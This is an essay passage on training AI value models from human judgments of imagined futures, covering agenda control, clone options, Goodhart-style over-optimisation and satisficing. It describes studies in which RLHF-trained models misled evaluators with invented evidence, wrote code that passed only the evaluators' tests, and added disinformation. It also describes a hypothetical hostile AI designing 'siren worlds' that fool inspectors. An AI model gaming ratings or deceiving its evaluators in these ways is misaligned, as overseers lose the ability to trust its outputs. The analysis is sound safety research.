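Developers can use this effect to correct labels from judges who have not deliberated. These judges resemble the participants before the discussion, so if they rate another future with simulated worlds 0.3 above B, the corrected gap would be −0.40. But the correction assumes that discussion would change people's minds about the other future by the same amount. A panel may have turned against future C because nobody could say who ran the servers, and that objection would not apply to a future in which residents own them. A correction from one pair of futures is therefore only a guess for other pairs, so developers need to have panels discuss several pairs that differ in who controls the simulated worlds.

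Large changes in opinion are also a useful warning that cheap labels may be unreliable. In the American forum, opinions of early disease detection hardly moved, so cheap labels are probably good enough for futures like that, but opinions of bionic eyes reversed. Developers could assign the next panel the futures on which opinions changed most, and meanwhile give similar futures a wider margin of error in the pessimistic score.

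Participants' reasons can supply features that the developers never listed. Participants at three of the six American sites wanted people to keep the right to refuse enhancements, though none of Cobb's five questions about the technologies mentioned such a right. Those at five of the six wanted fair access. A developer who read these reports would add "people can refuse" and "everyone can afford it" to the list of features, and have the generator produce futures that vary them. Reasons also reveal interactions between features. In the 2025 forum, people accepted risky uses of agents more readily if the user had to approve each action, which a single rating of a risky agent would not have shown.

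Whether to train on the later answers is partly a moral question. Fishkin's method is meant to show what the public would think if it had more time and information, and many people would want an AI system to act on their considered views rather than their first reactions. But residents who did not attend the event may still hold the original view. If an AI system recommends against future C because 65% of a well-briefed sample rejected it, 55% of the city may feel overruled. The council would have to explain the panel's reasons to them, which is easier if the developers have kept those reasons with the scores.

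Developers should also find out which part of the event changed people's minds. They could give one group only the briefing, have a second read and discuss it, and let a third question the experts as well. If the first group's opinions end up much the same as the third's, developers can skip the weekend event and spend the money on briefing more judges. Cobb notes that researchers have seldom made such comparisons.

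## Who decides which futures people are shown

Someone has to choose which futures a panel discusses, and that person can change which one ranks highest, even if every judge answers honestly and all the descriptions are fair.

Suppose five judges have settled views about the city. Three rank future A, where machines do nearly all paid work, above future B, where the law protects paid work, and B above the simulated worlds of future C. The other two rank B above C and C above A. If the organisers show only A and B, A wins by 3 to 2. If they add C and ask everyone about all three pairs, the table shows how many judges choose each future.

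| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Future B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Future C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A value model fitted to these 15 answers with the Bradley-Terry formula scores B about 0.3 higher than A, so it predicts that 58% of judges would choose B over A. Only 40% did, and no judge's opinion of A or B changed when C was added.

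### The pool as a yardstick

This happens because the fitting step favors options with the most total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks options by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an option's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. This is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a model that can give each option any score.

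Organisers can also change the result by showing some futures more often than others, without adding or removing any. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the count relative to the process that produces the options, so an option that appears more often counts for more. If organisers draw both futures in each pair from one pool, B overtakes A once accounts of future C make up more than a fifth of the pool.

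A council could reasonably prefer B, because every judge puts it first or second, while two of the five put A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options with strong but narrow support. But developers often replace the judges' answers on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that training on these majority choices ranks options by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. The council would therefore be recommended A instead of B because of a data-cleaning step that few people would think of as political.

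Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges who understand the rule also have a reason to lie. If two of A's three supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C.

### Near-copies

An organiser who prefers A could also put it back in first place by adding future D, which is the same as A except that everyone's income is slightly lower. All five judges rank D just below A, so the totals become 11 for A, 9 for B, 6 for D and 4 for C. D gives the judges nothing new to consider, but A gains five wins from it and B gains only two.

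Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, where adding a second, very similar Chinese restaurant can change the outcome. Language models constantly produce clones because they write the same answer in many slightly different ways.

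Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies of an option, called clones, can change the results of standard training, and showed the effect in a small experiment. A language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Value models trained on the original descriptions scored romance highest. After near-copies of some descriptions were added, the models scored art highest. The judges were simulated and the question was chosen to make the problem visible, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

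Their remedy weights each option by the share of all possible options that lie closer to it than to any other option in the data. In their illustration, the possible options fill a square and the data contain three of its corners, one of which has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside that corner gives the two a combined weight of only 0.42. In the Paris experiment, adding the copies barely changed the weighted scores.

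The guarantee assumes that judges are nearly indifferent between near-copies. This is false for A and D, and for the two histories that differ only in the words "nobody may leave", which the weighting would treat as copies. Even if the weighting makes A and D together count as one future, A's weighted win rate is still 65%, against 63% for B, counting a future as tied with itself.

Developers also have to define the possible futures and how to measure the distance between them. Halpern and colleagues note that, with this method, developers no longer have to find duplicates but must decide which futures count as close. Whoever decides this has much the same power as whoever picked the list.

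### What a chairperson can do

Political scientists studied this kind of power long before value models existed. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) examines majority votes on several issues at once, such as taxes and working hours. It proves that a chairperson can generally design a series of votes that leads from almost any option to almost any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

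Three judges and four futures are enough to show how. Dana, Eli and Fay rank futures W, X, Y and Z as follows.

| Judge | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | W | Z | Y | X |
| Eli | X | W | Z | Y |
| Fay | Y | X | W | Z |

The chairperson starts with W and proposes X, which wins with votes from Eli and Fay. Then Y beats X with votes from Dana and Fay, and Z beats Y with votes from Dana and Eli. Z is the final choice, although all three judges prefer W.

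Developers could do the same thing by accident if they compared each new future only with the current favourite to ask fewer questions. Each 2-to-1 result gives a score gap of 0.69, so the value model puts Z 2.08 above W and predicts that 89% of judges would choose Z, when none would. Asking 3,000 people with these same three rankings would only make the model more confident in this wrong prediction. Comparing all six pairs fixes this example and puts W first and Z last.

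Full comparisons don't always prevent this kind of failure, though. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model scoring options by their features can reverse a unanimous preference, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. Someone who fills the pool with comparisons about income can therefore affect how the model ranks two futures that differ mainly in freedom.

A real chairperson has less power than McKelvey's theorem suggests. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that, to control the outcome, the chairperson has to know everyone's preferences, and voters have to back proposals they only barely prefer. Moving the outcome away from the centre of opinion can also take an impractically long series of votes, while moving it towards the centre is easy. So an organiser is more likely to get their choice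 among fairly moderate futures than to win approval for one that nearly everyone hates.

Chairpersons also lose power if they have to announce all the votes in advance and voters know one another's views. Fay prefers Y to X, but she could then see that Y would later lose to Z, her last choice. She would vote for X instead, and X would beat Z in the final vote. The usual parliamentary rule that the last vote includes the existing situation also limits a chairperson's power. If W were the city as it is today, Z would face it in the last vote and lose 3 to 0.

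### A bad alternative makes a proposal look good

Organisers can have a lot of influence with just one proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes in which an official who wants the largest possible budget makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If voters reject it, they get a fallback set by law.

Suppose the typical voter wants a school budget of 100, and everyone votes for whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. If the fallback is 60, the official can get a budget of nearly 140 approved. If the fallback is 0, the limit is nearly 200, because the typical voter would rather spend far too much than close the schools. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where each school district's fallback depended on what it had spent in 1916. They expected districts that had spent little then to have larger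 budgets decades later, because their fallbacks were lower.

A value model can reproduce this effect without any official. Suppose developers compare future A only with a ruined city, and 95% of judges choose A. They compare future B only with the city as it is today, and 60% choose B. As with the plans for Lagos and Oslo, the formula alone can't rank A against B, but the usual penalty for large scores centres each pair on zero. A scores 1.47 and B scores 0.20, so the model predicts that 78% of judges would choose A over B, even though judges have only said that A is better than ruins.

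### Who chooses now

In ordinary RLHF, the language model in training usually generates the options people judge, so its tendencies determine what they see. People may still choose the topics. Procaccia and colleagues note that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the questions for one well-known dataset and could choose any subject.

Developers write the prompts and pick the acquisition function. A program then makes thousands of small choices about which futures to show, and nobody reviews them. Managers of hired labellers also remove queries they consider too confusing. The judges in the car-racing study skipped more than a quarter of their pairs, and a developer who discards skipped pairs of futures will probably lose the strangest ones.

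Organisers and funders make the choices at public events. The Danish Board of Technology chose its housing stories, and Meta chose the countries in its poll. The companies that backed the 2025 forum on AI agents sell products that the results could affect. That doesn't mean they slanted the questions, but a company is unlikely to fund a forum on whether people want its product to exist.

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios and found that people without professional expertise in the technology played a crucial part in creating or evaluating the scenarios in 64% of the papers. Non-experts wrote all the scenarios in 20% of the papers, wrote them together with experts in 27%, and only evaluated scenarios written by experts in 17%. Non-experts therefore wrote or helped write scenarios in less than half of the papers.

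The review also sorts the papers by how much power participants had.

| What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|
| Give feedback on set options | 21 |
| Change options that the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Help to create the options, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Lead the work and decide the outcome | 5 |
| Nothing, because the authors did it all | 3 |

Most value models would belong in the top row, since their judges choose between finished options. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers in that row. These are research papers, many of them about product design, so the proportions may differ at companies training AI systems. Only two of the papers used scenarios written by language models, but this will probably become the usual method for value models because it is so cheap.

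### Should experts choose?

Experts can remove futures that contradict themselves or couldn't happen. Barnett and colleagues' policy search often settled on infeasible measures when it left out the expert panel's ratings. Rating impossible futures wastes judges' time, and a value model trained on those ratings may favour futures that can't be achieved. Romer and Rosenthal also concede that a controlled agenda saves effort and always produces a decision, whereas open majority voting can cycle through the options without reaching one.

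But experts can judge what is infeasible next year much more easily than what is infeasible in 2080. They may also reject a future as unrealistic when they just dislike it, and the judges will never know that it was a candidate. Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that experts who try to anticipate technology have biases of their own. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a prediction may also sway decision-makers and so become more likely to come true. If every future on the list has machines doing most of the work, a council may conclude that this is inevitable and stop looking for alternatives.

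Using experts to choose the futures saves less money than it might seem. Suppose a generator has written 1,000 futures and people must choose 100 of them from one-paragraph summaries. At two minutes per summary, each person needs about 33 hours. Twenty residents at $20 an hour would cost about $13,300, and three experts at $100 an hour would cost $10,000. Either group costs about as much as having ten judges spend half an hour on each of the chosen futures.

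Members of the public are more likely to notice what experts leave out, such as the right to refuse that participants in the American forum insisted on. Residents are also more likely to accept a verdict against future C if people like them helped choose the futures it was compared with.

Drawing futures at random reproduces any bias in the pool. If most of the machine-written futures end in comfortable idleness, most of a random sample will too. A random draw does prevent organisers from hand-picking the final list, so it makes sense once several groups have contributed to the pool.

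I think experts should be able to correct a future but should have to give a public reason for removing one. If a resident describes a city that runs on free electricity, an engineer can explain what the electricity would cost, and the resident can revise the story. The resident's idea then stays on the list, and judges don't have to rate something impossible.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish the futures, the pairs, the prompts that produced them and the rule that selected them. The published material has to include the rejected futures, because the final list alone doesn't show what was left out. Outsiders could then refit the value model without future C and find that the order of A and B depends on it. The developers should run this test themselves, leaving out one future at a time. When removing a future reverses the order of two others, they can ask judges about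 that pair directly and tell the council that the ranking depends on the rest of the list.

Publishing the full set of futures before judging starts would make it easier for judges to vote strategically. Fay could protect herself from the chairperson only by voting against her real preference, and a value model would treat that vote as sincere. Developers could instead deposit the set with an independent body before the first judgment and publish it after the last. Outsiders could then check that nobody changed the set midway, and judges would have less opportunity to plan their answers.

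Participants can also write futures themselves. In one project that Barnett and colleagues describe, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they wanted there. Futures written this way start from how people live, which a generator can easily miss. But most residents can't write forty years of consistent history, and if a language model expands their one-page ideas, it adds its own assumptions again. The participants should therefore read and correct the expanded version before judges see it.

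An open call for futures can also be manipulated. A campaign that favours future A could submit dozens of slightly worse copies that A would easily beat. Limiting each person to one entry helps a little. Giving near-copies less weight also helps a little, but it doesn't work well when everyone can tell the copy is worse. Developers could also merge entries that differ only in the detail that makes one worse, and keep the version preferred by the people who submitted them.

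Rival generators are useful because people with different interests leave out different things. For the automation law, the council could ask employers, trade unions and a residents' association to produce futures separately, perhaps each with a different language model. Every group should get the same number of places in the pool, since otherwise the one with the most computing power would fill it. Each group could still use its places for weak futures that make its favourite look good, as D does for A. To discourage this, the council could let each group challenge a few of the others' entries. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would bring the result to what the typical voter wants or leave the winner with some of the power of a sole agenda-setter. If the three generators were trained on much the same text, the winner would probably keep a lot of that power.

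A panel of residents chosen by lot could decide which futures the judges see. But if the panel decides by majority vote, it can exclude the futures that matter most to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar problem using an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income American students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Reading about the grant takes richer students a few seconds, but poorer students may need the money to go to college at all.

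The panel could instead let each member nominate one future without anyone else's approval. Suppose only 5% of residents would think of nominating a future in which people can't leave the simulated worlds. A panel of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 60 has a 95% chance. Enlarging the panel would help less than reserving places for the groups that the law would affect most, such as people close to retirement or workers in the jobs that machines would take first.

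Judges should also be able to reject the futures they are shown and describe ones that are missing. A third answer, "neither of these is acceptable", would distinguish judges who like both futures from those who find both appalling, and the organisers could use the descriptions to decide which futures to add next. If a third of the judges reject both futures in a pair, the organisers should look for alternatives before training on the remaining answers.

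## What happens when futures are searched for the highest rating

Even if the list of futures is fair, the descriptions are balanced and the judges answer honestly, the procedure can still go wrong in its last step, when an AI system searches for the future that the value model rates highest. A future may get the highest rating in a wide search because it is very good or because it suits the way people judge futures, and people can't tell which from the rating alone. Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score that the score no longer measures what its designers intended.

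### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the one-step hypotheticals, made this argument in 2014 with a thought experiment about a hostile AI. Its makers have restricted it to designing futures and showing them to people. It can't lie about a design, and if people approve one, events follow it exactly. The argument has five steps.

1. Any inspection is much simpler than the future it examines. Judges can tour some of the city's streets, read some statistics and question some residents, but they can't follow nine million lives for forty years.
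2. The hostile AI can therefore design a future that passes every check and contains terrible suffering where no check reaches. Armstrong calls this a siren world.
3. Siren worlds are possible futures whether or not anybody designs them. A search through all possible futures would also come across them, and it would rank them near the top.
4. Other futures rank highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. Armstrong calls these marketing worlds. Their residents might spend all day announcing how happy they are, while people in a happy city have other things to do.
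5. A better inspection only changes which futures come out on top, because the search then favours whatever does best on the new inspection.

In a siren version of future C, every resident visitors meet can leave the simulated worlds at will, and surveys show record satisfaction. But the surveys go only to people who have logged out in the past year, and a tenth of the city can't log out. This can happen without anyone planning it. Among millions of ways to organise the city, some will have surveys that miss the trapped residents, and those cities will score better than otherwise identical ones with surveys that include them.

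### The best of a thousand and the best of a million

A search for the highest rating can mislead even without siren worlds. Suppose each future's rating is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of a high rating is true value and half is error.

| Futures searched | Winner's rating | Winner's true value | True value of the best future available |
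|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A council that believed the ratings would be disappointed, and more so after a wider search. The wider search still finds a better future, but searching a thousand times as many futures adds only 1.1 points of true value. The benefit is smaller when the judges are less accurate. If their errors had a standard deviation of 3, the winner's true value would be about 1.0 in a search of 1,000 futures and 1.5 in a search of a million.

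### Errors with a heavy tail

Normal errors of this size practically never exceed 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² (for x of at least 1), so one future in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. In a search of a million futures, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the next largest about 770. True values differ by only a few points, so they have almost no influence on which future is rated highest. The true value of the highest-rated future averages less than 0.01, compared with 0 for a future picked at random. In a search of 1,000 futures it averages a little under 0.1, so the wider search finds a worse future on average.

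Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error in the ratings is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as developers raise the minimum rating, the average true value of the futures that meet it approaches the average of all futures.

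To reach a rating of 1,003, a future worth 3 needs an error of 1,000 and a future worth 0 needs an error of 1,003. With the heavy tail above, the smaller error is only 0.6% more likely, so a future's true value barely affects its chance of reaching that rating. With normal errors, a future worth 3 needs an error of 5 to reach a rating of 8, which is hundreds of millions of times more likely than the error of 8 that a future worth 0 needs. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of futures rated above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

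Developers usually try to limit errors by keeping a trained system close to the one they started with. They subtract from its score a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. This doesn't reliably help when errors have heavy tails. With the errors above, a system could behave as before 99.5% of the time and choose outputs with errors over 1,000 the other 0.5%. Its average score would rise by about 10, but the penalty would be only 0.04. By comparison, the penalty for always choosing from the top 0.1% of outputs would be 6.9.

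Existing value models seem to have lighter tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts for two language reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring inputs to one model reached only 2.2, against an average of 0.3. But they could test only a tiny share of possible texts, and they suspect that real errors depend on true value, in which case the reassuring theorem would not apply. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a value model for whole futures.

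A bounded rating scale, such as 0 to 100, rules out enormous errors but also hides enormous losses, like the year of famine in future A. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developers capped its reward.

### Is a high rating still good evidence?

Readers who debated the argument with Armstrong objected that a high rating is still the best evidence available. If ratings track true value at all, the top-rated future should be better on average than a random one, even if it is a marketing world. This is true in the model with normal errors, and even in the heavy-tailed example the top-rated future is no worse than a random one.

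To show that the highest-rated future is likely to be bad, Armstrong needs the added premise that looking good uses up something that being good requires. He compares a ruler whose people are happy and free with one who controls people like puppets. An inspector will probably prefer the second ruler's city, because that ruler can make people display whatever the inspection measures. A city could make the same trade-off with money by spending its hospital budget on the streets that visitors see.

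Rating errors can do damage even without heavy tails if they depend on a future's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which judges rate very good and very bad futures perfectly but make errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on futures whose true value is between −1 and 1. Among futures rated above 6, mediocre ones outnumber excellent ones by about a million to one. Even a very wide search will therefore almost certainly pick a future worth no more than 1, although about one future in six is better than that.

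Another objection is that good futures may outnumber deceptive ones. A siren world has to contain both the misery and whatever hides it, and a happy world may be easier to create than a convincing fake. Armstrong accepts that this may be true of siren worlds, but marketing worlds don't need to hide anything. The number of good futures also matters less when a system always picks the top-rated one, because it would choose a single siren world rated above all of them.

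### Settling for good enough

Armstrong's main remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any future rated above some threshold instead of searching for the highest-rated one. The system could choose at random among the acceptable futures or, as one reader suggested, take the first one it finds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one future in 100 is good, is worth 5 points and passes inspection. One in a million is a siren world, which is worth −1,000 points and gets the highest rating. The rest fail inspection.

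| Rule | Chance of a siren world | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-rated of 1,000 futures | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| Take the highest-rated of a million | 63% | −630 |
| Take the first that passes | 0.01% | 4.9 |

Satisficing does best here, but only with a modest bar. Suppose the council insists on an excellent future worth 10 points, and only one future in 100,000 is that good. Siren worlds still pass and now make up 9% of the accepted futures, so the average value falls to −82. The theorem about raising the bar describes the same failure, and Kwa and colleagues note that their model could represent a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random. Developers would have to set the bar without knowing how common siren worlds are.

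One reader was also uneasy about a plan that amounts to pursuing a flawed goal less effectively. Satisficing doesn't stop a system from accepting a dangerous plan either. For example, a future in which the council hands the city to another AI that maximises ratings might easily be accepted.

Constrained search limits which futures the system considers. Armstrong imagines 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which charities to support. Together they give about 33 million possible futures. He thinks so few futures are unlikely to include a marketing world, but he expects them to include an acceptable one because the decisions matter. If siren worlds were as common among these futures as in the table, there would be about 34, so the remedy depends on siren worlds being much rarer among realistic futures. Armstrong also requires that none of the decisions put a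 rating-maximiser in charge.

A council could go further and consider only a dozen workable automation laws. In the model with normal errors, this would lose about half the true value of searching 1,000 futures, which seems worth accepting if the larger search carries even a small risk of a siren world.

### What training on approval has produced

Training a language model on people's approval is also a search for high ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way on tasks with known answers. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to check each answer. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each one.

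| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training, and the evaluators put in as much effort as before. The question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, backed by invented or selectively quoted evidence. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

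Nobody told the models to mislead evaluators, and they did so far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. The models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But these evaluators could check an answer against the passage, whereas a judge reading about future C has no such passage to check.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou used a very mild search to train models on the choices of simulated customers. In one method, the model wrote two messages, the customers chose between them, and the model was trained on the winner. El and Zou also tried this with election campaigns. The share of campaign statements containing disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% for one model and from 5.08% to 6.41% for another, although both had been instructed to stay truthful.

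When the simulated voters had demographic profiles instead of biographies, election disinformation didn't rise on average, but populist rhetoric still did. If this effect of the audience carries over to futures, a search would find different marketing worlds for different groups of judges.

Current AI models can also be more persuasive than people developers might hire to argue the other side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change participants' opinions on British policy issues by text. The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

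Much of the AI models' advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims. A generator can easily fill a 7,000-word future with claims.

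These models had instructions to persuade and could respond to each person, so a written description may have less effect. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A value model trained on ratings collected straight after reading would reflect the larger effect. Developers could ask some judges again months later and treat a big drop in their ratings as a sign of persuasion, although people also forget good arguments.

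### A judge who can only say no

Developers could reduce the pressure on judges by asking for a veto instead of a rating. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. In case the design fails, he considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome once and answer only yes or no.

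How strongly a judge's approval indicates that a future is good depends on how the AI chose that future. Suppose the judge approves 80% of good futures and 5% of bad ones. If 90% of the futures the AI might propose are good, an approved future is good 99% of the time. If only 1% are good, an approved future is good 14% of the time. If the AI has searched for futures that the judge will approve, the judge could approve close to 100% of the bad ones it finds, and approval would then be almost no evidence that a future is good.

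Repeated vetoes can also amount to a search. If developers revise the AI after each answer, ten yes-or-no answers carry enough information to pick out one future from 1,024. The judge would then exert about as much selection pressure as a search for the best of 1,000 futures, even though she never rated any.

Yudkowsky also expects good futures to horrify the judge. He imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge would block moral progress if she vetoed whatever shocked her, but might let through something terrible if she tolerated shocks. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and concludes that a Last Judge might be necessary but would be "nontrivial to set up safely". In the city example, a judge's disgust at future C could be a sound warning or just a reaction to the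 unfamiliar, and a single yes or no doesn't show which.

### Keeping the generator out of the training

Developers can prevent some of these failures by not letting the system they train on ratings write what judges see. One model would propose automation laws, and a separate model would predict and describe where each law leads. Only the proposing model would learn from the scores, and the describing model would never see the proposing model's arguments, much as RLHS keeps the conversation out of its simulator. The proposing model then couldn't raise its score by writing more attractively.

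As with RLHS, the system could still get higher ratings from laws whose effects the describing model predicts too favorably, and with enough attempts it probably would. Developers can limit the number of attempts and have several different generators predict each law's outcome. They can also show judges the futures that the value model rates highest, as ReQueST does, and retrain the value model before the system acts.

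A final check that takes little work is to have new judges rate the winner from a newly written description. In the model with normal errors, the winner among 1,000 futures has a rating of 4.6, and if the new errors are independent, its second rating will average 2.3. The council can use the size of the drop to estimate how much of the first rating was luck. But the check can't detect errors that both groups of judges share. If the new description also leaves out the residents who can't log out, the second rating may be as high as the first.
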